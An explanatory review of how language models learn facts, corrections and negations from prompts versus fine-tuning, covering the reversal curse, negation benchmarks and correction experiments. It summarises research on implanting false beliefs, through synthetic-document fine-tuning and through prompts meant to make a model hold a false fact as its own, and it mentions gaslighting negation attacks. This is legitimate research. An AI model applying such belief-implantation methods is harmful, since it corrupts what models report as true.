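# Corrections and negations in language models: learning from the prompt and learning by training

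## How does a model learn from its prompt, and how does it learn from training?

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user can give it new information in the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, or a developer can change the model itself by training it on that information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) supplied the same documents both ways and found that models often drew conclusions from them more flexibly when the documents were in the prompt.

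The difference between learning from the prompt and learning by training affects how people can correct a model. A negation states that a claim is false ("the Orvane Bridge did not open in 1931"). A correction replaces the false claim with the true one ("it opened in 1934"). Both usually mention the false claim in order to reject it, so a model that learned the wording but not the rejection would end up worse informed than before. Understanding how that could happen requires a rough picture of what goes on inside the model during each kind of learning.

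### Tokens, weights and attention

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes the full procedure.

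Explaining these two kinds of learning requires distinguishing weights from attention. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the model answers. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and one of the Llama 3 models that researchers often use for experiments has 70 billion.

Earlier tokens affect the next prediction through an operation called attention. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector. In every layer, it multiplies that vector by matrices of weights to get three more vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, converts the results into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values. The result feeds into the next layer (GPT-3 has 96). This is how a "not" thirty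 words back can change the vector at the current position, and therefore the prediction.

The matrices are the same for every prompt, but the model computes the shares again for each one, so the same weights can produce one answer when the prompt contains a correction and another when it does not.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3. They used the term mainly for tasks. The prompt held some 10 to 100 worked examples, such as English words with their French translations, and the model had to continue the pattern with no change to its weights. Later studies also use the term for facts in the prompt. "Learning" is a loose word here, and Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns something new from the examples or recognises a pattern from its training.

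### What one step of training does

Training starts from a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(token | earlier tokens)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the sum runs over the tokens of the training text. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss (with natural logarithms), and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Tokens to which the model gave a low probability therefore account for most of the loss, and tokens it predicted with near certainty add almost nothing.

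The training program then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. A gradient update moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η · (gradient of L)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Put in words, one update makes the training text slightly more probable, each token given the tokens before it. In practice an update covers a batch of many texts at once.

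The formula has no term for truth, so true and false sentences contribute to the loss in the same way. The loss on a retraction is low when the model predicts the retraction's wording. Training could still teach a model what is true, since predicting a large and varied body of text may well require keeping track of which claims are true, but we can't tell from the loss alone whether it does.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how much one update teaches a model about a single fact. They resumed training OLMo, a model with published training data, and every 100 steps replaced part of the normal batch with passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars under a leader named Zorgon. After each step they checked the log probability of key phrases. It jumped soon after the model was trained on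 a passage, then partly fell back as training continued on other text. Ten exposures together produced a lasting gain.

The jump was largest for a sentence in the exact trained wording, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for a sentence that combined several statements from the passage. When the researchers reworded the passage for each encounter, the gap between trained wording and paraphrase almost disappeared. Verbatim repetition gave bigger jumps, but they faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two methods had reached a similar level. A single update therefore has a small effect that is tied at first to the wording of the passage. The effect needs repetition to last, and varied wording to depend less on the original wording.

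### Pretraining, fine-tuning and adapters

Developers apply this procedure in stages. Pretraining builds the model from scratch on an enormous body of text. Xiao and Zhu list 0.3 trillion tokens for GPT-3 and 36 trillion for the largest Qwen3 model of 2025. Fine-tuning then continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller, more selective set of texts, often tens or hundreds of thousands of examples.

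The loss in fine-tuning may cover every token of a document, as in pretraining, or only some of them. When developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions, they usually compute the loss only on the tokens of the desired response. The instruction still influences the predictions through attention, but the model isn't trained to predict the instruction itself. An update therefore makes a correction's wording more probable if the loss covers the correction, and otherwise only changes what the model tends to write after it.

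Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which is now common in the experiments on implanted facts. The pretrained matrix W₀ stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices A and B whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. A square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, has about 151 million entries. With r = 4, the two thin matrices together have 98,304. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. *BaLoRA* (2026), a Bayesian variant, builds on the same formula.

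After training, a developer can add BA to W₀ once and run the result like any other model. A low-rank adapter is therefore a real but constrained change to the weights. Hu and colleagues found that such adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on standard language tasks. Those tasks did not include implanting or correcting single facts, so this result may or may not extend to them.

### One correction, two routes

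An invented correction might read, "An earlier edition gave 1931 as the year the Orvane Bridge opened. That was an error. The bridge opened in 1934."

A user pastes the text into the prompt and asks how old the bridge was in 1950. The right answer is 16; using the rejected date would give 19. While producing the answer, the model can use attention to draw on both dates and on the words "that was an error" between them. Its weights don't change, so if the user asks again in a new conversation without the text, the model no longer has the correction and can only guess or answer that it lacks the information.

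Now suppose a developer instead fine-tunes the model on the correction, perhaps in several hundred wordings, with the loss on every token. While the model processes each training text, the text works just like a prompt, and the model can attend to "that was an error" when it predicts "1934". Only the change in the weights lasts. The update makes "1931" more probable after "An earlier edition gave" and "1934" more probable after "That was an error. The bridge opened in".

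Then someone starts a new conversation and asks when the Orvane Bridge opened. This context contains neither of those lead-ins and did not occur in training, and the loss does not specify how the two increases should carry over to it. The developer hopes the model will answer 1934, but the same training also made 1931 more likely near the bridge's name. Experiments are needed to find out whether the rejection of 1931 carries over along with the date itself.

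In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) made this comparison on a large scale, though with new information rather than corrections. They wrote 75 invented news items, each with five questions whose answers depend on it, and supplied the items either in the prompt or by fine-tuning. One item defines a new operation, "addiplication", as (x + y) · y, and one of its questions requires the model to calculate the addiplication of 3 and 4. The answer, 28, does not appear in the item.

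### Repeating, inferring and believing

That last question shows why "the model learned the statement" is an ambiguous thing to say. It can mean at least three things.

A model may be able to repeat the statement, giving 1934 when asked what year the bridge opened. It may also be able to infer from the statement that nobody crossed the bridge in 1932, but a model that can repeat a statement may still be unable to draw inferences from it. The best-known example is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that need "B is A". Lampinen and colleagues therefore use rephrased versions of the training statements only to check that the model learned them, and test mainly with reversals and syllogisms. They use nonsense words in these tests (if femp are more dangerous than glon, are glon less or more dangerous than femp?) so that the model cannot rely on what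 it already knew.

The third meaning is that the model gives the statement the right degree of belief. A correction from the book's publisher should make the model drop 1931 and rely on 1934. The same words in an anonymous comment should perhaps only make it mention that sources disagree. "Belief" here describes behaviour, as it does in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), where a model counts as believing a fact when it behaves as if it does.

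Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed the most detailed tests of this third kind. They gave models false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F), through prompts and through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that treat a claim as true. They then tested for three properties. The model should apply the fact where nobody mentions it, for example when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It should stick to the fact when a second model argues against it over four turns of debate. Its internal activations on the claim should resemble those on true statements.

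A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In their experiments, models given a false fact in the prompt readily used it in inference tasks but often gave it up when challenged. The prompt would have looked successful on a test of inference alone.

The studies also score their answers in different ways:

| Study | Main models | What counts as success | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | OLMo, 1 and 7 billion weights | Higher log probability of a key phrase, in trained or new wording | Repeating, with some inferring |
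| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | The correct option gets the highest likelihood | Inferring |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 to 32 billion weights | Correct multiple-choice answer about a consequence | Inferring |
| Slocum and colleagues | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | Answer fits the false fact better than the true one, with and without challenge | Inferring and believing |
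| Sutradhar and Roger | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | Answer acts on the fact and never names the prompt as its source | Believing |

The last two rows differ, although they look alike. On Sutradhar and Roger's measure, the belief rate, the Qwen3 model scored only 0.09 on simple questions with a false fact in its prompt, before any special training. The model often went along with the false fact, but it nearly always added where the fact came from, and the measure counts such answers as failures. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored the prompt in nine cases out of ten. This way of scoring is reasonable for their purpose, which is to make a model hold a false belief as its own. Someone who wants a model to treat unverified claims with care would count many of the same answers as good. Slocum and colleagues would probably have scored many of them as belief, because their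 judge model assesses only which version of the facts an answer fits better.

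## How much better do models use new facts from the prompt than from fine-tuning?

The difference depends mostly on what the model has to do with the fact. If a question needs the fact in a form that did not appear in training, models usually do better with the fact in the prompt. In the most extreme experiment, they answered almost every question correctly from the prompt and almost none after fine-tuning. If the task is to learn a pattern from many examples and apply it to similar ones, fine-tuning often works as well as prompting or better.

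### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named the effect, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one group of facts the name came first, and in another the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The researchers then tested the model on every fact in both directions, asking for the description given the name and for the name given the description.

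After training on sentences with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the correct name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description for a name only 0.1% of the time. For facts with the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. The 50.0% is low partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. The researchers also checked the model's probabilities for partial learning that its written answers might not show. Given a description from a name-first fact, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set.

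"The Reversal Curse" found that models fine-tuned on facts stated only as "A is B" failed to infer "B is A". The failure persisted across different models and training settings, and when the dataset grew from 3,000 to 40,000 documents. Adding other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible, didn't help either. Yet a model with "A is B" in its prompt can readily infer "B is A".

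The training loss partly explains this. For a sentence of the form "A is B", the loss includes a term for predicting B after A but none for predicting A after B, so an update makes the first prediction more likely but doesn't directly train the second. A model could still learn the second indirectly. People who write "A is B" often write "B is A" elsewhere, and a model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of both. Berglund and colleagues describe the reversal curse as a failure to learn this pattern.

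Ordinary pretraining shows signs of the same effect. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents and asked for the famous child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though they counted a success if any of ten attempts was right. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment because the researchers did not know how often each order appears in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid discussing private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without that kind of training also named parents more reliably than children.

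Later work has mostly tried to train models in the missing direction too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and got far better results on reversal tasks. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that ordinary next-token training still left reversal accuracy near 0% on four datasets, three of which they tested with Gemma-3, a Google model with 4 billion weights. They then put a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence, so that the model sometimes had to produce A after seeing B. Accuracy rose to 45.0% on the invented celebrities and 16.7% on a set of nonsense-word comparisons. The two conditions started from slightly different versions of Gemma, so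 the size of the gain is a little uncertain. In a second check that avoids this problem, they never blanked out A, and accuracy fell to 0%.

The model seems to need practice at predicting A from B before it can do so, and even then it may store the two directions as separate associations. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, and it could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. However, a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link between the two directions.

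So a developer who trains a model on the invented fact "the Orvane Bridge opened in 1934" can't count on the model to answer "which bridge opened in 1934?" correctly.

### The same documents, in the prompt and in training

Berglund and colleagues mentioned learning from the prompt only briefly, but Lampinen and colleagues compared it directly with fine-tuning. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity dataset's 3,600 training examples or put all of them in the prompt. They then gave the model a description and scored four names, one of them correct. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with the dataset in the prompt and near zero after fine-tuning.

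Guessing among four names would give 25%, and the model scored near that before training, so fine-tuning pushed it from chance to near zero. This happened because the dataset also included a second group of celebrities, whose facts appeared in both orders. Their names did come after descriptions in training, and the model learned to prefer them at the end of such a sentence, whatever the description was. It therefore chose them even when the right answer was someone whose name had appeared only before the description. This kind of error is a concern when training on corrections, because the training text then contains a wrong answer as well as a right one.

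The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller on a dataset of a hundred comparisons between nonsense things, such as femp and glon. Each comparison appeared in ten training examples with different openings, and the model had to choose between a correct reversal and a contradictory one. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the nonsense words had narrowed the gap, so they replaced the celebrities' names in the earlier dataset with nonsense, and performance from the prompt dropped a lot. Models apparently use a long prompt less well when it is full of unfamiliar words. If so, experiments with nonsense words understate how well models use ordinary text in a prompt.

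Fine-tuning beat chance on syllogisms, but putting the examples in the prompt worked much better. The model saw 69 examples such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon". The test then named two of the things and scored six possible statements about them. The correct statement in this example is "All troff are yomp". Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word association can solve some syllogisms without any logic. A model that has seen "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z" may favour "all X include Z" because the words appear together. If "some" replaces "all", the same association gives a wrong answer.

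The richest dataset comes closest to how facts occur in real documents. It describes 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, taken from the real world and disguised with invented words. Dogs become "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The researchers spread these facts over 2,200 short encyclopedia-like articles and then tested four things:

- rephrasings of trained facts, in the same direction;
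- reversals (from "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds");
- deductions (gruds are abmes, abmes are rony, so gruds are rony);
- held-out categories, about which the training text gives only the parent category.

Wrong options used properties that belong to something else in the dataset, so that a familiar-sounding word was no help.

Models did better overall with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning, most clearly on reversals and deductions. But this time fine-tuning alone produced above-chance accuracy on reversals. Other facts in the articles may have helped, since a model can use "eagles have wings" to get from "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird". If so, the reversal curse is worst for isolated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues found near-zero accuracy on reversals after ordinary training on a version of this dataset, but they used a different model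 and required it to write the answer, whereas Lampinen and colleagues compared the likelihoods of given options. A weak association can make the correct option more likely than the others without being strong enough for the model to write it unprompted by options.

On the held-out categories the prompt helped very little, which may be partly because it left out relevant facts. On their largest datasets the researchers put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because models got confused as the context grew longer, and a fact that appears in few documents could easily have been left out. The smaller sample also makes the prompt's lead over fine-tuning elsewhere more impressive.

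Forgetting seems to explain only part of the gap. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and the prompt to an open-book one, so some advantage for the prompt is unsurprising. But GPT-3 remembered the facts well enough to produce 96.7% of the names in the trained direction, and it still could not answer in the reverse direction. Some of the gap does look like forgetting, because in the 110-category dataset models also did somewhat better with the prompt on simple rephrasings of the facts.

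### Invented news

Park and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 on plausible news, spread evenly over five domains (mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events). People may need to teach a model news like this, whereas nonsense words and celebrities described in one line are clean experimental materials that nobody needs a model to learn.

One item defines "addiplication" as (x + y) · y. The question applies it to 3 and 4, and the options are 7, 28, 12 and 24. A reader going by the name alone would guess 7, the sum, or 12, the product. With the definition in the prompt, the model has to copy the formula, put in the numbers, and get (3 + 4) · 4 = 28. After fine-tuning, it first has to recall the formula in a conversation that looks nothing like the training text. The instructions allow it to write out its reasoning before it answers, so it could recite the definition and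 then calculate. If it fails, the cause is probably recall in an unfamiliar setting, because the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

Other items work almost like corrections, because the model has to let the news override what it learned earlier. In one item, a runner named Andres Patel has run 100 metres in 9.50 seconds and is now the fastest man in the world. The question is who holds that title, and Usain Bolt is among the options. In a coding item, the Python library numpy now accepts "dim" as another name for the parameter "axis", and the options include both the new output, [4, 6], and the error message that the old version would give. Park and colleagues usually included an option that a model without the news would be likely to pick.

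They fine-tuned a low-rank adapter on short conversations in which a user asks for news on a topic and the assistant replies with an opener such as "Sure!" followed by the news item, word for word. The two smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, did poorly even with the news in the prompt, which left little room for fine-tuning to do worse. Models with 3 billion or more weights answered well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning, and this gap appeared in all five domains.

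The fine-tuned scores are favorable in one respect, because the researchers tested eleven checkpoints in each training run and reported the best. For small models, the best was often the one before any training. By the end of training, accuracy had almost always fallen to zero on a test where guessing gives 25%. Perhaps the models had stopped answering in the required format after training on thousands of replies that only recited news. If so, some of the apparent failure to use the fact is damage from training on such a narrow range of text. Reporting the best checkpoint limits the effect of this damage on the scores but probably does not remove it.

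In another respect, the set-up was hard on fine-tuning, because each item was always worded the same way. Chang and colleagues had already found that what a model learns from a passage is tied at first to the passage's wording. Training on text that spells out a fact's consequences, or on question-and-answer pairs that the model writes itself, narrows the gap between fine-tuning and prompting.

In most runs, fine-tuning on the news also made models worse, during training, at answering with that same news in the prompt. Longer training often restored the ability, and Park and colleagues could not identify the cause.

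### Where fine-tuning keeps up or wins

Several studies before 2023 argued that models adapt better to unfamiliar data from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning. Most of them compared a very large model given examples in the prompt, such as GPT-3, with a fine-tuned model of around 350 million weights. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using the same models and the same number of examples. The models were from Meta's OPT family and ranged from 125 million to 30 billion weights, and the main experiments used 16 examples.

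The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the hard test used pairs whose shared words can suggest the wrong answer. At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning scored 8 to 12 percentage points higher on this test than prompting with examples. At 30 billion the two were about level. Fine-tuning did better partly because most OPT models could hardly do the task from the prompt, scoring about as well as a program that always gives the more common answer. Results also varied considerably with the choice of examples. Still, the earlier conclusion against fine-tuning depended largely on the size of the models.

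Ghosh and colleagues went further by removing meaning from the task. They defined artificial languages with layered grammars. In one, a symbol might expand into "9 8 7" or "8 7" with equal probability, and other symbols into other runs of digits. An 8 is always followed by a 7 in this grammar, so a string containing "8 8" is invalid. They gave 18 open models valid strings, either up to 1,024 as training data or as many as would fit in the prompt, and then checked whether the models gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. Their score, the AUC, is the chance that a model gives a random valid string a higher probability than a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

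Every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 when trained on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for the Qwen models. Fine-tuning also did better in most models when both methods used the same number of strings, and only a few models, such as Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, did nearly as well from the prompt. Fine-tuning's advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the grammar between learning and testing. Both methods did well on the language with one altered rule and poorly on languages that differed more.

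The choice of symbols also mattered. Results from the prompt were worst with tokens that the model had barely seen in pretraining, while results from fine-tuning were barely affected. This fits what happened when Lampinen and colleagues gave the celebrities nonsense names. Training can make unfamiliar symbols familiar, but a model reading a prompt has to rely on what it has already learned about them.

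The result was even more lopsided on a very simple arithmetic task. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) gave models strings of 20 zeros and ones and asked them to say, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far was even or odd. For 1, 0, 1, 1, the right output is odd, odd, even, odd. An answer counted only if it was right for all 20 digits. Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma 2 scored no more than about 2% with 300 worked examples in the prompt, but 100% after fine-tuning on about 100 examples. The much stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 20% with 100 examples in the prompt.

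These results and the reversal curse measure different things. In the parity task, every training example has exactly the form of the test question, and the model needs a procedure that works on all of them. The celebrity task tests separate facts, using questions in a form that never appears in the training text.

### What tips the balance

The number of examples matters even when the task stays the same. Bornschein and colleagues compared the methods using three sizes of Gemma 2 on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks that were difficult for 2022 models. They also combined the methods by fine-tuning the model on prompts that already contained worked examples and giving it such examples again at test time. The percentages are average accuracies.

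| Gemma 2 model | Examples available | Prompt only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 30 | 37.2 | 27.3 | 55.3 |
| 2 billion weights | about 150 | 37.6 | 50.7 | 67.5 |
| 9 billion weights | 30 | 57.1 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
| 9 billion weights | about 150 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| 27 billion weights | 30 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 72.3 |
| 27 billion weights | about 150 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 81.8 |

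At every model size, prompting works better with 30 examples and fine-tuning works better with 150. The prompting scores barely change between the two because these models could not make use of the extra examples. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar pattern with an invented variant of calculus in which, for instance, bˣ turns into xᵇ. Prompting results stayed flat as examples were added, while fine-tuning results started lower and improved.

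More training doesn't always help, though. When Bornschein and colleagues had the model translate from Kurdish and Bemba into English, it did slightly worse after fine-tuning than with examples in the prompt. They suspect that the model already wrote English about as well as it could, and that fine-tuning made its English somewhat less polished.

Smaller models tend to gain less from the prompt, since a model has to be fairly capable to use one well. The smallest Qwen models could not reason about the news, most OPT models failed when the facts were in the prompt, and a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse from the prompt than after fine-tuning on some parts of the 110-category test, including the deductions. Larger models do not always use the prompt better, though. Ghosh and colleagues found that Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model beat its 12-billion-parameter one from the prompt.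 Still, the studies in which the prompt does worse than fine-tuning tend to use small or old models, and none of the studies here tested anything near the strongest models of 2026. I would not treat the exact gaps as current if the reversal result had not held up from GPT-3 to Gemma-3.

Fine-tuning is thus the better choice when a developer has a hundred or more examples of one task and expects more questions of the same form. The prompt is better for a handful of facts that users will ask about in many different ways, provided the model is capable and the context isn't too long or too strange. A single correction fits the second case because it is one short statement, and the questions that depend on it may start from the bridge, the year, or something that follows from the two.

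Fine-tuning may be a decent way to teach a model how to treat corrections in general but a poor way to teach it any particular correction. A developer could collect thousands of examples in which a text withdraws a claim and a good answer respects the withdrawal, and models learn that sort of repeated pattern well from fine-tuning. None of these experiments tested this, because all of them presented new statements as true.

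## How well do models handle negations and corrections in the prompt?

A correction requires the model to reject one statement and accept another, so putting it in the prompt works well only if the model handles words such as "not" properly. Current models handle them unevenly. Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, made no mistakes on a set of logic puzzles about negation, but it gave the excluded answer about 40% of the time when researchers asked it questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?"

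### Early failures

BERT, an early Google language model, fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) gave BERT and similar models sentences with a blank, then the same sentences negated. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. On the largest set, about 20,000 facts, BERT's first choice was the same with and without the negation 45% of the time. For one version of ELMo, an older model, the figure was 89%.

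The test was a little unfair, since the models had to put some word in the blank. A second experiment, which is closer to what happens with corrections, put a wrong answer in front of questions that BERT had answered correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". BERT now filled in "talk". When the wrong word was one that BERT already found fairly plausible, its accuracy on the largest group of questions fell from 100% to about 40%. Adding twenty neutral sentences between the wrong word and the question only brought it back to about 59%. A correction also puts a wrong answer into the prompt, although it labels the answer as wrong.

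Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary training text for models to learn negation. They trained a new BERT on an artificial corpus with as many negative sentences as positive ones, where "x is not bad" could be inferred from "x is good". The model reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen but got only about 20% of the unseen ones right. When they fine-tuned BERT on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every unseen sentence correctly. So BERT could learn what "not" does from labels, but it didn't learn this from predicting words, even in a balanced corpus.

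In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) asked much larger models to label 381,300 sentences as true or false. They generated the sentences from a database of word meanings. For example, "Bills are commonly part of birds" is true, and "Bills are never part of birds" is false. Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion weights, which had no training in following instructions, called almost everything true. It correctly labeled 96.3% of the true positive sentences and 3.1% of their false negations.

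Google's Flan-T5, which did have instruction training, called almost every negated sentence false. It therefore scored 96.1% on negated sentences that were false, but only 6.2% on true ones, such as "Bills are never part of human bodies". A test with only one of the two kinds would have given the wrong impression of how well the model understands negation.

Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own sentences raised another model, Vicuna, to 95.7% overall, above the roughly 90% that two human checkers scored on a sample. But the improvement depended on which forms of negation the training included. One version was trained on positive sentences and on negations of the main clause, like "Kissing is not commonly done by engineers". It scored 96.1% on new negations of that form, but 34.6% on sentences that put the negation elsewhere, like "Bricks are made of clay in no context".

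### Newer models still repeat the excluded answer

These old models had to answer at once and were far weaker than today's, so one might reasonably expect the problem to have gone away. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* with about 105,000 negated questions about facts, reasoning problems and pictures. They asked each model the ordinary and negated versions separately, then counted how often its answer changed among the questions it had answered correctly in the ordinary form.

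Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights repeated the original answer in 71% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the larger model did better. The version with 4 billion weights repeated the answer in 61% of cases and the version with 27 billion in 37%, the lowest rate of any model. When models did change their answer, they nearly always gave one of the right kind, such as another city.

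Some of the repeated answers may come from models guessing that the "not" is a typo and that the user meant the ordinary question, since people rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but a model could still make this guess.

But their findings inside the models suggest a more mechanical cause. In Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, adding a negation shifted the vector at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction whatever the question. When the researchers subtracted that shift, the original answer came back in up to 48.6% of cases. After the shift, some of the model's attention operations draw less on "Spain", which weakens "Madrid". Others draw more on "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city, and other components strengthen a favourite candidate such as "Paris".

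On this account, the model reduces its support for "Madrid" without using its knowledge of the capital to decide what to rule out. If that support is very strong, the reduction may not be enough to stop the model from repeating "Madrid". This fits the finding that models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it, and when it was also their most likely answer under negation. The researchers traced the mechanism in four open models, so it may not hold for GPT or Claude.

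A model can fail to exclude an answer *because* it knows the answer well, which also affects corrections. A bare negation ("the Orvane Bridge did not open in 1931") leaves the model to find an alternative, just as these questions do. A correction that supplies 1934 should be easier, since attention can pick the new date out of the prompt. The bridge is also invented, so the model has no confident answer to suppress. Correcting something the model learned well in pretraining is probably harder, particularly if the correction gives no replacement.

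### Where negation works

The best result for current models comes from puzzles in which "not" has a precise meaning. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) generated sets of rules such as: *a* is true if *b* is true, *b* is true if *c* is not, *c* is true if *d* is not, and *d* is true if *b* is not. The puzzle is to determine whether *a* is true. If *b* is true, then *c* is not, so *d* is, and so *b* is not, which is a contradiction. Assuming that *b* is not true also leads to a contradiction.

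Logicians treat such a loop in several ways. Under one, *a* is undefined. Under another, the answer is yes if *a* is true in at least one consistent account of the rules, so here it is no because there are no consistent accounts. Under a third, the answer is yes if *a* is true in every consistent account, which holds trivially when there are none. The prompt specified which reading the model should use, and solver programs supplied the correct answers.

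Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got all 480 of these prompts right. OpenAI's older o4-mini scored 81% on the reading that allows "undefined". Its typical mistake was to work out that the loop was undefined and then treat that as false in the next step. Three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. On more than half of the puzzles, their answer changed when the researchers only reordered the rules.

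Claude Sonnet 5 is perfect here but fails 40% of the time on "What is not the capital of Spain?" The puzzles involve no remembered facts for the model to suppress, but this explains at most part of the gap, because Yoon and colleagues also asked about pictures, where the model can see the answer, and Claude still repeated itself in 26% and 31% of cases on the two picture sets. It seems more likely to me that Claude does better on the puzzles because their prompt defines "not" and makes it the whole point of the task, while in the other test it is one small word in an otherwise familiar question, though neither experiment isolates this difference. If that is the reason, a prompt should state a correction prominently and spell out what follows from it.

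*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found large differences in accuracy between negation with a prefix (as in "unlikely") and negation with the word "not", although the meaning was the same. It also cites Elkins and Chun's audit of ethical decisions, in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. An instruction that depends on a "not" is therefore risky with at least some models.

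### Corrections during a conversation

When a user tells a model that it is wrong, the model also has to judge whether the user is right. A model that always accepts the correction would do very well on a test where the user is always right.

Sutradhar and Roger ran such a test on Qwen3-8B by putting a false fact in the system prompt, the part of the prompt that a developer writes before the user's first message. A user then asked whether the fact was accurate, objected that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally claimed to have checked authoritative references. The model asserted the false fact from start to finish in only 0.6% of conversations. The other 99.4% include conversations in which it rejected the fact from the start, so the result doesn't show how often the model accepted a correction. The user also offered no evidence beyond the claim that sources disagreed, which someone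 who was wrong could make just as easily.

*Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025) tests the reverse situation, in which reasoning models answer questions with images correctly and users then deny the answers. A good model would pass both tests, which requires it to weigh each objection on its merits rather than respond to all objections the same way.

Text in the prompt can also change a model's answers without contradicting them. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, gave 21 open models true statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" and asked whether each was true, false or neither. They then repeated the question after a list of 100 statements about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". After the list, the median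 model no longer answered "true" for about half of the true city statements it had previously answered correctly. When the list used places from well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, the figure was 27%.

The models had to pick one of three letters, and a long list of nonsense may have made them more likely to pick "neither". They might have done better if they could answer in free text. But the result goes against the idea that a model reading a prompt applies each statement only where it is relevant.

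### Learning from a long document

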